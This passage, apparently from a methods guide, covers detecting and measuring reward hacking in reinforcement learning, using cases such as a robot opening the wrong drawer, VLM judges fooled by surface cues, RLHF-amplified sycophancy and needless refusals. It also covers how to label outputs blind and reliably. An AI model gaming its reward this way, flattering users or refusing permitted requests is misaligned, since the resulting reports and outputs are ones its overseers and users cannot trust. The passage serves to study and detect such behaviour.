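Here *W*<sub>*h*</sub> is the share of all outputs that belong to group *h*, *n*<sub>*h*</sub> is the number read from it, and *k*<sub>*h*</sub> is the number of those that show the exploit. Suppose a reviewer reads 50 outputs from the top-scoring 5% and 50 from the rest.

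| Group | Share of all outputs | Outputs read | Exploits found | Rate in group | Contribution to overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-scoring | 5% | 50 | 20 | 40% | 2.0% |
| The rest | 95% | 50 | 1 | 2% | 1.9% |
| Both | 100% | 100 | 21 | | 3.9% |

Without weights, the estimate would be 21%, more than five times too high. The weighted estimate has a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points, the same as for a purely random sample of 100. But the random sample would contain about four exploits, while this one contains 21, which makes it much easier to see what the exploit looks like and how it varies.

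The second group is essential even if it seems dull. If none of its 50 outputs had shown the exploit, the rate there could still have been as high as 6% by the rule of three, and the overall rate could have been anywhere from about 2% to nearly 8%.

Weighting can also shift a result in the other direction. In the hand audit of 200 answers mentioned earlier, Lyu and colleagues agreed with their automatic checker on 195, or 97.5%. The answers came from several groups of unequal size, and after weighting, agreement rose to 99.7%.

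Some published rates come from high-scoring outputs alone. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* tracks the share of answers with the planted exploit among those that scored at least 0.99. This is a sensible way to find when the exploit began to appear, which was its purpose, but a reader who took the figure as the rate across all answers would probably overestimate how common the exploit was.

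A team with a held-out metric, a measure of quality that it did not use as the reward, can look where the metric and the reward disagree. *From Accuracy to Robustness* sampled 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint and regraded the policy's answers with GPT-4o. The two sets of grades stayed close until about step 450, when the training judge's grades rose sharply and GPT-4o's did not. Most of the exploits it then found were single symbols or long stretches of gibberish.

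Comparing averages is a slow way to use such data. An exploit in 1% of answers would move the average by at most one percentage point, which is easy to mistake for noise. But in a sample of 1,000 answers, it would produce about ten that the training judge accepted and GPT-4o rejected, which a person could read in a few minutes. If the two measures use different scales, the reviewer can rank the outputs by each and start with those whose ranks differ most.

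This method misses any exploit that scores well on both measures, such as the darkened pictures in Wang and colleagues' work. It also flags cases where the held-out metric is wrong. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) reports that a held-out score for generated images rose along with the reward early in training and later stalled or fell. The researchers identified two exploits, adding people the prompt had not mentioned and drifting towards anime. The stalled score was a reason to look at the images, but the researchers could not have identified either exploit from the score alone.

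### Which checkpoint, and whose choice of clips

A team that inspects only the final checkpoint sees an exploit when it is most obvious, but usually after most of the training budget has been used. The team may also misjudge what happened earlier in training. In the run with the lone brace, a reviewer who looked only at step 300 would have seen "Thought process:" and might not have learned that the judge had a second weakness.

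The scorer tends to overrate the checkpoint with the highest reward, so that checkpoint is a good place to look for exploits but a poor guide to a typical run. Rocamonde and colleagues chose their checkpoints this way from four runs, so their results don't show how the other three runs turned out.

Picking the last checkpoint before the outputs deteriorate, as Black and colleagues did, is sensible for a model that people will use, but it hides the worst exploits.

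For gradual change, the best choice is a matched set, like the rows of pictures that Black and colleagues made from the same prompt and seed. The researchers who trained the image generator with added checks automated a similar comparison, in which a judge sees the trained and untrained generators' pictures for the same prompt side by side. They showed the judge each pair in both orders because judges can favour the first picture.

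Text samples also provide evidence that comparison matters. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* tested language models as reviewers of its six exploited runs. One type of reviewer looked at three outputs from each of 16 evenly spaced steps, judged each step separately, and missed the exploit in three runs. Another type compared early outputs with late ones, guessed what had changed, and then repeatedly halved the interval in which the change must have begun. It found the exploit in all six runs, but it could also run its own calculations, so its better result may be only partly due to how it sampled outputs.

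A reviewer who follows the same 20 rows of pictures for the whole run can miss an exploit that appears only on kinds of prompt outside the matched set. Drawing the set at random and adding some new prompts at each inspection reduces this risk.

Published clips are the hardest to interpret. A striking clip proves that the behaviour happened at least once. OpenAI's video of the robot hand shows the trick clearly, but viewers can't tell from the video how often the robot used it. Clips of good behaviour are even weaker evidence, because if a policy exploits the scorer in half of 40 rollouts, there are still 20 clean ones to choose from.

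Choosing the clips by a stated rule solves most of this problem. Luo and colleagues illustrate one of their comparisons with the first evaluation seed, which they chose without regard to what happened in it. Posting the first ten rollouts, whatever they contain, would be just as easy and would give readers a rough idea of the exploit rate.

### Showing that training increased an exploit

Seeing an exploit in a trained policy does not show that training caused it, because the initial policy may have behaved the same way. The robot trained to open a drawer, for example, opened the wrong one in 14.1% of rollouts before training and 25.0% after. A reviewer who watched 20 clips from before training would have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, so finding a few wrong drawers in 20 clips of the trained robot would not show that the fault was new.

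Twenty clips of each policy are too few to show reliably that the trained policy has a much higher rate of wrong drawers. The expected counts are about three for the initial policy and five for the trained one, but in roughly one comparison out of four, the trained policy would show no more wrong drawers than the initial one.

The number of clips needed depends on the two rates, *p*<sub>1</sub> before training and *p*<sub>2</sub> after, and their average, *p̄*. For a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time and detects a real difference 80% of the time (its power), each policy needs about

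$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

With 14.1% and 25.0%, this comes to about 207 clips per policy, ten times as many as it takes to see one case.

| Rate before training | Rate after training | Outputs needed per policy |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 15 |
| 5% | 20% | 76 |
| 14.1% | 25.0% | 207 |
| 5% | 10% | 435 |

A small sample is therefore enough to demonstrate an exploit that takes over a run. Detecting a moderate increase in an exploit's frequency takes hundreds of labels. Using the same prompts and seeds for both policies can reduce that number, because differences in difficulty between prompts then affect both policies equally.

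Selecting outputs by score can spoil this comparison. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* measures the share of hacks among the trained model's outputs on prompts where that model scored higher than the initial one. In several settings this share was higher than among all outputs, and the researchers conclude that training was creating new failures.

That conclusion does not follow from the comparison alone. Suppose a policy hacks on 20% of its attempts, and hacks score 1 while everything else scores 0. If we draw two answers to every prompt from this policy and keep only the prompts where the second answer scored higher, every remaining second answer is a hack, compared with 20% overall, even though no training has taken place. The paper's direct comparisons are better evidence. For the smallest model under the reward that favoured refusal, a stronger VLM graded the outputs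 almost one point out of ten lower after training than before.

A comparison of 207 clips per policy covers only the two policies sampled. Deng and colleagues found that the point at which hacking takes over can differ considerably between runs with the same settings, so hacking may increase in one run but not in the next. To attribute an increase to the scorer rather than chance, a team needs to label outputs from several training runs, and preferably from some runs with a different reward as well.

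## Checking whether a strange output is an exploit

An odd output can have four causes. The policy may have learned to exploit the scorer. The scorer may be too weak to tell the odd output from a good one, so the policy isn't rewarded for improving. The task may be beyond the policy's ability. Or the flaw may have been present in the initial policy and remained after training. Among the humanoid tasks, crossing the arms probably failed because of the scorer, and standing on one leg probably failed because of the humanoid's body.

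Five tests help separate these causes, and it makes sense to start with the easiest. In order, they are reading the score, comparing with the initial policy, changing only the suspected cue and scoring again, trying a second scorer or view, and checking whether the behaviour grows with training. The table shows what to expect when only one cause is present.

| Cause | Score of the odd output | Initial policy | Score without the suspected cue | Share during training |
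|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | High | Shows it less often | Falls | Rises |
| Scorer too weak | Close to that of a good output | Often shows it already | Hardly changes | Roughly level |
| Task too hard | Low | Also fails | No cue to remove | Roughly level |
| Earlier flaw | High or low | Shows it as often | Falls only if the flaw earns reward | Roughly level |

### The score and the initial policy

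A score means little until the reviewer compares it with the scores of other outputs for the same task. In the drawer experiments by Luo and colleagues, Robometer gave the initial policy's wrong-drawer episodes a mean score of 0.61, compared with 0.64 for successes and 0.32 for all episodes. Opening the wrong drawer therefore scored nearly as high as succeeding and about twice the average. If an odd output scores below the average, training is probably already discouraging it, and the reviewer can usually treat it as an ordinary failure.

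The comparison with the initial policy works best when episodes are paired by prompt and random seed, because each pair shows what the new behaviour replaced. Luo and colleagues did this on a second drawer layout with five trained policies and 512 seeds, giving 2,560 pairs. An ordinary failure became a success in 302 pairs and a wrong-drawer failure in 189. Only 45 successes became wrong-drawer failures, and 50 wrong-drawer failures became successes. So the policies had become better at opening drawers, including the wrong one, rather than switching from the right drawer to the wrong one.

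### Removing only the suspected cue

Sometimes an exploit and an honest mistake produce the same score and the same true result. Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, built a task in which an agent checks customer orders against delivery records. The score is the share of orders on the agent's list that it has marked complete. The agent can take orders off the list, and it can mark an order complete without checking it. Three scripted episodes with six orders all earned a perfect score, though only half of the work in each was done correctly.

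| What the agent did | Score | Correct orders | Score after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tried all six orders and made mistakes in three | 1.0 | 50% | 1.0 |
| Checked three orders and marked all six complete | 1.0 | 50% | 0.5 |
| Checked three orders and took the other three off the list | 1.0 | 50% | 0.5 |

The repair clears unsupported completion marks, or puts the missing orders back on the list, and then recalculates the score. If the score drops, the manipulation had raised it. The mistaken agent's score stays at 1.0 because that agent hadn't manipulated anything. Kezendirane notes that the test can't distinguish a deliberate shortcut from confusion, but a team that wants to fix its reward doesn't need to know which.

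The same test works on text. *DynaCF* (2026) describes edits that keep an answer's content while neutralising its formatting, length, tone or stock phrases. It then looks at the margin by which a scorer prefers that answer to a rejected one:

$$m = R(x, y^{+}) - R(x, y^{-})$$

The margin is *R*(*x*, *y*<sup>+</sup>) − *R*(*x*, *y*<sup>−</sup>), where *x* is the prompt, *y*<sup>+</sup> the preferred answer, *y*<sup>−</sup> the rejected one and *R* the score. If editing the surface features moves the margin from 0.3 to −0.1, the scorer now prefers the other answer, so those features had determined its original preference. A reviewer who suspects self-praise can delete the praise and score the rest again. For the picture of eight turtles under misspelt lettering, it would be enough to paint over the letters and ask LLaVA the same question again.

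An edit may change more than the reviewer intended, so a control is useful. After deleting the self-praise from one copy of an answer, the reviewer can delete an equally long, harmless passage from another copy. If both scores fall by the same amount, the scorer may simply give longer answers higher scores.

Altering the policy's input tests whether the policy uses the evidence at all. In *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, Xu (2026) trained a model to answer multiple-choice questions about videos, with a reward based mainly on whether the answer was correct. When the frames were shuffled, the model's answer stayed the same for 75% to 78% of the questions early in training and about 91% later. Some of these questions may have been answerable from a single frame, which shuffling leaves intact, so the increase is better evidence of a shortcut than the high percentages themselves.

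### A second scorer or a second view

If a second scorer gives the odd output a low score, the first may well be wrong. If the two agree, that is much weaker evidence that the first is right, because scorers share mistakes. RoboReward-8B, a natural choice for checking Robometer's scores on the drawers, would have seemed to confirm Robometer's mistake. On the initial policy's episodes, it gave wrong-drawer failures and successes the same mean score, 0.95, compared with 0.79 for all episodes.

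Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) report in *Robometer* that they built Robometer on the VLM Qwen3-VL, and that RoboReward is a fine-tuned version of the same VLM. They had noticed that RoboReward often gave the maximum reward when a robot picked up the wrong object. In their test on a real arm, training on Robometer raised success from 20% to 85%, while success with RoboReward reached 55%. This result did not mean that Robometer could tell one drawer from another.

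*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer, or with the same base architecture, share more of their errors, and that accurate models do too. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language-model judges. The usual formula for the number of independent opinions that *n* correlated ones are worth gives

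$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho} = \frac{10}{1 + 9 \times 0.21} \approx 3.5$$

which matches their own estimate. The dependence was stronger still among the most accurate judges, including judges from different companies. Combining scorers during training has the same limit. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that averaging or otherwise combining several reward models reduced reward hacking but left the exploits that fooled all of them.

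Newer general-purpose models do not solve this. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) shows a robot dropping a product into the wrong basket. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna both scored the drop as progress, and Claude's estimate rose to completion. The estimate from VLAC-Cut, a specialised model, correctly ended near zero. But in another recording, a robot failed three times to put flowers in a vase, and VLAC-Cut's estimate rose during each attempt.

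A second camera can also show that a low score came from a limited view rather than a failed task. In another example from *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, a robot put a bottle opener in a drawer and closed it. The front camera showed every step, but the wrist camera missed the placement, and most of the models gave less credit when they had only the wrist view. When two views disagree, the reviewer should first check which one shows the decisive event.

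A second check is most useful when it differs in kind from the first. It could be a simulator's record of positions, a program that counts objects, or a person's review.

### Growth during training

An exploit should become more common as training continues, but so will many good habits, such as showing calculations. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* therefore dates the start of an exploit only once the behaviour is common enough among highly scored answers and the gap between the training judge's scores and those of an unbiased version of it is large enough. Most teams have no unbiased version, but they can roughly estimate the gap using scores from a stronger judge.

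The experiments in that paper also show that exploits and good work can grow together. During the first 60 steps, the researchers measured how strongly each planted habit was associated with success at the task. In the run where the exploit began at step 116, the odds that a successful answer showed the habit were 1.09 times the odds for an unsuccessful one. In the run where it began at step 478, the ratio was 0.53. Habits that accompanied success generally took hold sooner, perhaps because training rewarded them along with the good answers. The pattern is tentative because there were only six runs, but it means a reviewer shouldn't dismiss a growing habit just because the answers that contain it are often right.

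The change can be sudden or gradual. In the video experiment, Xu saw nearly all of it between steps 16 and 24, in two runs with different seeds. A penalty for answers that stayed the same after shuffling reduced the share of unchanged answers to 60% when it began before this jump, but left it between 78% and 88% when it began later. On the second drawer layout, wrong-drawer failures rose gradually, to 0.7, 2.0, 2.7 and 3.8 percentage points above their starting level after 10, 20, 30 and 40 rounds of training.

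A strange behaviour might become more common during training even if the scorer isn't responsible. For example, a robot that practises opening drawers might open more of the wrong ones under any reward. Showing that the scorer is responsible requires a control run with a different reward.

### A robot that opens both drawers

Luo and colleagues ran this control on a task in which a robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer was already partly open, and an episode counted as a wrong-drawer failure if the robot failed at the task and pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further. They trained the same initial policy five times on Robometer's score and five times on the simulator's own measure of how far the middle drawer had opened. Each run had 40 rounds of 126 episodes. They tested every final policy on the same 512 seeds, and later moved three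 policies from each group to a real robot arm, a Franka Research 3, without further training. The arm made 120 attempts with the initial policy and 120 with each group.

| Policy | Success in simulation | Wrong drawer in simulation | Success on the robot | Wrong drawer on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
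| Trained on task completion | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Training on Robometer raised success by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. Training on task completion raised success by 13.9 points and changed wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error. Wrong-drawer failures rose in all five Robometer runs, by between 9.2 and 13.5 points. After three more runs per reward, Robometer had produced 8.3 points more wrong-drawer failures than task completion across all eight pairs, with a 95% interval of ±3.3 points. On the real robot the difference was 14.2 points, with a wide interval from about 4 to 25.

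The effect did not depend on one scorer. Wrong-drawer failures rose by 11.6 points in three runs with RoboReward-8B and by 11.1 points in three runs with Robometer's published training recipe, which ends an episode once the estimated probability of success passes 0.6. The effect also did not depend much on the definition of failure, since it appeared at every threshold from 5 to 40 mm.

The simulation figures come from labels that a program computed from the drawers' positions. People watching videos did not make this discovery. A viewer who kept the instruction in mind could easily see which drawer had opened, but would have needed a couple of hundred labelled clips per policy to notice that the rate had risen.

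### Which behaviours training makes more common

Robometer scored wrong-drawer failures slightly below successes, so it may seem odd that training on it produced more of them. The explanation comes from a standard result about training that maximises reward while penalising distance from the initial policy. The best policy under that compromise is

$$\pi^*(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(\tau)}{\beta}\right)$$

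where τ is a rollout, π₀(τ) is its probability under the initial policy, *r*(τ) is its score and β sets the strength of the penalty. Training of this kind keeps the initial policy's rollouts but changes their weights. A high score increases a rollout's weight, and a small β makes the increase larger.

The rule gives a rough picture of what happened with the drawers. The table assigns every rollout its group's mean score and uses an illustrative β of 0.5. The score of 0.18 for other failures follows from the other means.

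| Outcome | Share before | Mean score | Weight, exp(score/0.5) | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 3.60 | 29.7% |
| Wrong drawer | 14.1% | 0.61 | 3.39 | 23.0% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.18 | 1.43 | 47.3% |

Both drawer-opening outcomes become more common, while the low-scoring failures become less common. When the penalty is strong and the policy moves only a little, an outcome becomes more common whenever its mean score exceeds the mean of the competing rollouts, even if it doesn't outscore success. The same condition makes a weak scorer exploitable. Robometer's inability to tell the drawers apart would have done little harm if everything else had scored just as well.

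Luo and colleagues reweighted the 512 individual episodes until the mean score had risen as much as it did in training. The rule predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-drawer failures by 7.2. Over eight runs, they actually rose by 10.0 and 10.2 points. The rule got the direction right but underestimated the exploit, perhaps partly because reweighting, unlike training, cannot create new behaviour.

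Identifying which outcomes compete with each other takes some care. In a second task, the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The initial policy chose a cube mainly by its position, so stacking the decoy took the place of stacking the target, and those were the two outcomes to compare. Robometer scored stacks higher when the cube came from one position. Before training, the researchers predicted that decoy stacks would increase in only one of three arrangements. In that arrangement they rose from 20% to 69%, and in the other two they fell from 18% to zero.

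The rule's predictions were correct in all nine studies, and seven of those predictions came before training. This is strong support for the rule, because an explanation devised afterwards can fit almost any result. However, the studies shared two tasks and a handful of initial policies, so they are not nine independent confirmations.

The rule also applies to language models. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) uses it to explain why training on human preferences can make models agree more often with a user's false beliefs. In the simplest case, this happens if answers that agree with the false belief have a higher mean reward than the others.

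Under strong optimisation, the highest scores matter more than the averages. In separate experiments, Luo and colleagues froze the policy and let training choose only which of 24 fixed noise inputs to give it. In one run, training settled on the inputs with the highest Robometer scores. Over 64 test episodes, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 and successes fell from 12 to 4. An ordinary plot of success would have revealed the problem in this run.

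### How a good overall accuracy hides the problem

As noted earlier, Robometer scored successes above failures about 85% of the time overall, but only 54% of the time when the failures were all wrong-drawer cases. This measure is called the AUROC, and its overall value is a weighted average:

$$A_{\text{all}} = \lambda A_{\text{wrong}} + (1-\lambda) A_{\text{other}}$$

where λ is the share of failures that involve the wrong drawer. Of the 424 failures, 72 did, so λ is about 0.17. Against the other 352 failures the AUROC was 0.914, which gives

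$$0.17 \times 0.539 + 0.83 \times 0.914 \approx 0.850$$

The overall figure would still have been about 0.76 even if Robometer had ranked every wrong-drawer failure above every success, and about 0.93 if it had never ranked one above a success.

Overall accuracy is still worth measuring. In simulated tasks, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a scorer's accuracy and the success of policies trained on it. The drawer results are consistent with this because success did rise, but overall accuracy is a poor guide to which failures will also become more common.

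To find out what Robometer's scores depended on, Luo and colleagues rescored the same episodes with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", the mean score of the successful episodes fell to about 0.01. With "open the top drawer", episodes in which the robot had opened the middle drawer scored 0.75, while those in which it had opened the top drawer scored only 0.60. The scores reflected the kind of task but not which drawer the instruction meant. This may be because Liang and colleagues trained Robometer to reject mismatches by pairing videos with instructions for different tasks from across their data. A model can reject most such pairs without telling two drawers apart.

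### Putting the wrong drawer back

In the most direct test in the drawer experiments, the researchers changed only the suspected cue. After each episode, they restored the simulator's state at each of the eight frames, returned every object that the instruction did not name to its starting position, and rendered the frames again. Robometer then scored the new frames. The mean score for wrong-drawer failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, while the mean for successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61. Most of the score for those failures had therefore come from the movement of the wrong drawer.

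The test can also be used to fix the reward. Luo and colleagues used the score of the redrawn frames as the reward in three new runs. Success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by 1.9 points, practically the same as with the simulator's measure of task completion. On the real robot, these policies succeeded about as often as the policies trained on ordinary Robometer scores, but opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials instead of 24.2%. On the stacking task, decoy stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%.

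Two controls make the explanation convincing. Rendering the frames again without moving anything back did not help, so the extra rendering did not cause the improvement. A cruder rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved by more than 1 mm, made the policy much worse, and successes fell to 25 out of 512. Of the initial policy's 88 successes, 85 had nudged another drawer at least that far, so the rule withheld reward from nearly all of them. A cue that accompanies an exploit may also accompany good work, and penalizing it every time it appears can do more harm than the exploit.

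The repair needs a simulator that can restore and redraw a scene. A team without one can still do the check before training by watching and labeling the initial policy's episodes, scoring them, and comparing the mean scores. On videos of the initial policy's 120 real-robot trials, Robometer's scores averaged 0.59 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.10 overall, so the rule would have predicted trouble there too.

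### Failures that the reward newly favours

Exact labels from a simulator are rarely available for text. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* instead combines the score with the comparison to the initial policy in a single number, the newly rewarded failure rate:

$$\text{NRFR} = P\big(\text{hack} \;\big|\; r(y_{\text{trained}}) > r(y_{\text{initial}})\big)$$

One metric takes the prompts where the trained model's answer gets a higher reward than the initial model's, and measures the share of those answers that a judge classifies as hacks. This isolates bad answers that the reward function scores above the old ones.

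The judge's overall hacking rate does not account for the reward. In the experiments on answering harmless questions about images and refusing risky ones, one reward gave 1.5 points for answering a clearly harmless question and subtracted 1.5 for refusing it. The judge counts a needless refusal as a hack, but refusing a clearly harmless question loses reward, so it is an ordinary failure that the newly rewarded failure rate will usually exclude. On ambiguous questions, the same reward gave 2.0 points for refusing and 0.5 for answering, so a needless refusal there is much more likely to be an exploit.

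The measure's name is slightly misleading, because the measure does not check whether the initial model's answer was also bad. The reward subtracts 0.01 points per word. If both models needlessly refuse and the trained one uses ten fewer words, it scores 0.1 higher and its refusal counts as newly rewarded, even though the initial model failed in the same way. To find failures that training created, a team should also require the initial answer to be acceptable. It is also not enough for the rate to exceed the overall hacking rate, for the reason given in the previous section.

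The paper also studies questions about charts. Under a reward that checked only the format of the answer, the reward rose to 4.7 times its starting value while accuracy rose to 1.1 times. The difference is partly arithmetical, since an accuracy that starts above 21% can't reach 4.7 times its starting value without passing 100%. Still, it shows that most of the gain in reward had little to do with reading the chart better.

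A related problem is invented evidence. In the paper's main example, the trained model answers a question about a chart correctly but supports the answer with details that the chart does not contain. Removing the invented details and scoring the response again would help to classify this case. If the score drops, the details were raising the reward. Otherwise, they are an ordinary error.

Some rewards do increase when an answer includes such details. In the experiments with harmless and risky questions, the researchers used keyword matching to give a bonus for mentioning things in the image. The hacking rate rose by 2.2 to 3.4 points at all four model sizes. In the chart experiments, they had a VLM judge whether the answer was based on the image, and the hacking rate fell from 10.0% to 8.5%.

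That last result needs caution because the same model, Qwen3-VL-235B, both judged hacking and supplied the new part of the reward. The trained models may partly have learned to satisfy the judge. They also belong to the Qwen3-VL family, which makes shared mistakes more likely. The researchers used a model instead of large-scale human annotation because they had hundreds of checkpoints to evaluate, and they acknowledge that their hacking rates may reflect the judge's biases.

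## Making reviewers' judgements reliable

The drawer counts in the previous section came from a program that read the drawers' positions. Most teams have no such program, so their exploit rates depend on a reviewer's judgement of the videos. The reviewer may misread a clip, and may be more likely to do so when the mistake favours the result they hope for.

### One rater and five buckets

One author of Rocamonde and colleagues' paper labelled all the humanoid's rollouts alone. The rater sorted each 100-step rollout into one of five buckets, according to whether the humanoid had done the task correctly for 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 time steps.

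The team published the condition for each task. Kneeling required both knees on the floor, and losing balance or kneeling "in the air" did not count. Hands on hips had to rest on the base of the hips, not the chest. Hands that touched without crossing did not count as crossed arms.

These written conditions settle questions that the prompt leaves open. CLIP received only the words "a humanoid robot kneeling", and a humanoid falling with bent knees might match them quite well, but the written condition excludes such a fall. Anyone who doubts the results can also apply the same conditions to the published videos.

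The cut-off for success is less clear. The main text requires the correct pose for at least half of the time steps, but the caption to the raw labels counts only values above 50 as successes, so rollouts in the middle bucket pass only under the first rule. The buckets are also coarse, so whether a rollout with about 40 correct steps passes depends on how the rater rounds.

Relying on a single rater is a bigger problem, because nobody knows how much a second person would have disagreed. This rater had also run many of the experiments, and the paper mentions no blinding. The team conceded that bias was possible. It is unlikely to explain the jump from 0% to 100% between CLIP models, but a stricter or more lenient rater could easily have changed the 64% success rate for hands on hips. The labels also recorded only how long the humanoid held the pose, so if it had knelt correctly while doing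 something strange with its arms, the data would show an ordinary success.

### Rules before viewing, labels out of sight

A team should write its criteria before it views the clips it will count. Otherwise they can shift to fit what the clips show. The first draft won't cover every borderline case, so it helps to try the criteria on a few pilot clips, revise them, and then label new clips.

Reviewers should not know the score, the checkpoint or the training method behind a clip. *Evidence of Experimental Bias in the Life Sciences* (Holman, Head and colleagues, 2015) compared 83 pairs of similar experiments in evolutionary biology, one blind and one not, and found that reported effects were about 27% larger without blinding. The paired experiments may have differed in other ways, but the paper also cites three analyses of medical trials in which blind and unblinded assessors judged the same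 patients, and these found exaggerations of 27%, 36% and 68%. According to the paper, the bias is strongest when researchers expect a particular result, measure something subjective and have an incentive to confirm their prediction. All three conditions apply to an author who grades their own robot.

Keaney, Jones and Mulder (2024), in *An undergraduate classroom experiment illustrates an effect of observer bias*, tested the effect directly by having 81 students count the pecks of pigeons in the same 62-second video. They randomly told each student to expect either hungry or well-fed pigeons, which had no detectable effect. But students who said they had expected hungry pigeons counted about 11 pecks a minute, and those who said they had expected well-fed ones counted 37% fewer. This difference is weaker evidence than it seems, because the students reported their expectations along with their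 counts. Some who had watched a busy pigeon may have decided afterwards that they had expected a hungry one.

A second, firmer result is that the students favoured birds that fed when they chose which to watch. Only 10% of their observations were of birds that never fed, compared with 34% of birds in a random sample of the flock. A reviewer who browses for clips to label may similarly favour lively ones, so a program should pick the clips.

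*Sexual behavior dysfunction and sickness behavior as an early warning indicators* (2026), a study of quails, shows how to arrange the blinding. Someone who did no scoring gave each treatment group a random code and revealed the codes only after the statistical analysis. Two observers first checked their agreement on 10 pilot videos, then scored the study's videos independently. When reviewers judge a trained policy, a colleague can rename the files and mix in clips from the initial policy. Blinding will sometimes fail, for example when training has turned every picture into a cartoon. Asking reviewers to guess which policy produced each output will show how often they can tell.

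Reviewers who label outputs to estimate a rate should use different outputs from those searched for exploits, with the scores hidden. The earlier advice to look at outputs with the score in view applies only to searching for exploits.

*Intra- and Inter-Observer Reliability of Qualitative Behaviour Assessments of Housed Sheep* warns of observer drift, in which people unconsciously change how they understand a definition. If a reviewer labels early checkpoints in the first week and late ones in the second, drift can look like an effect of training. Shuffling the checkpoints prevents this confusion, and having the reviewer label a few clips again later measures the drift.

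The label form should include an "unsure" option. Without it, reviewers have to guess, and the team can't tell those guesses from confident labels. Suppose a reviewer marks 12 of 100 clips as exploits, 80 as clean and 8 as unsure. The team can then report a rate between 12% and 20% and review the eight again. Dropping difficult cases makes results look better than they are. In *Hippo* (2026), a language-model judge agreed with human labels on 183 of 194 recordings of agents, or 94.3%. The researchers had already excluded five recordings on which the two annotators disagreed and one that was inconclusive. If all six had counted against the judge, agreement would have been 91.5%.

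Finally, the form needs a space where the reviewer should note anything odd that fits no category before choosing a label. Otherwise, a reviewer with a list of three known exploits may mark a clip that shows a fourth as clean. These notes can suggest new categories, but the team should use new clips to estimate how common each one is.

### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Having two reviewers label the same clips independently will show how much the labels depend on the reviewer. The share of clips on which they agree is a poor measure when exploits are rare. If each reviewer flags 10 of 100 clips and they have five flagged clips in common, they agree on 90% of all clips, even though each reviewer flagged only half of the clips the other did.

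| | B flags | B does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| A does not flag | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 90 clips, but nearly all of those are clips that neither flagged. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*<sub>*o*</sub> is the observed agreement and *p*<sub>*e*</sub> is the agreement expected if both reviewers flagged clips at random at their own usual rates. They would both flag a clip with probability 0.1 × 0.1 and both pass it with probability 0.9 × 0.9, so *p*<sub>*e*</sub> is 0.82. This gives

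$$\kappa = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.44$$

The reviewers achieved less than half of the possible improvement over chance. This estimate is imprecise because it comes from only 100 clips, and its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.8.

Three recent papers report almost the same raw agreement between two people, but very different kappas. In *RideWay* (2026), two blinded annotators judged how agents used tools. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), two authors chose the better of two answers for each of 200 examples. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), paid annotators decided whether an automated scorer's findings about conversations between agents were correct. The chance column below follows from the other two columns.

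| Paper | Raw agreement | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RideWay* | 78.3% | 37% | 0.66 |
| *Reward Shaping* | 78.0% | 53% | 0.53 |
| *Inter-Agent Influence* | 76% | 72% | 0.14 |

Reviewers with similar totals can also disagree on individual examples. In the reward-shaping paper, one author preferred the policy's answer in 70.0% of the examples and the other in 71.5%, yet they disagreed on 44 of the 200.

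Kappa also depends on how common the exploit is. Suppose two reviewers each catch 90% of exploits and wrongly flag 5% of clean clips, with independent errors. If half the clips contain the exploit, their raw agreement is 86% and kappa is 0.72. If only 5% contain it, raw agreement rises to 90% but kappa drops to 0.41, although the reviewers are just as skilled. A fall in kappa between two checkpoints therefore doesn't show that the reviewers have become careless.

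When kappa is low, the disagreements are usually worth reading. *Inter-Agent Influence* examined 48 of them and found that half concerned a single label, refusal, which the scorer had applied when one agent declined another's request. A clearer definition of refusal might have removed many of these disagreements.

Other disagreements arise because reviewers set different thresholds. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts looked for invented values in long transcripts without knowing the model, its score or an automated judge's label. Their agreement (kappa) was only 0.40, which the paper attributes to differing thresholds. The automated judge reached 0.71 against the experts' majority vote, probably because voting cancelled out some of the differences. Where a measurement is available, a stated threshold is better than a vote. For the cabinet robot, a threshold of 20 mm of movement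 determined whether an episode counted as opening the wrong drawer.

High agreement doesn't mean the labels are correct. If the same camera angle fools both reviewers, they will agree and kappa will be high.

### Reviewers who see only part of the situation

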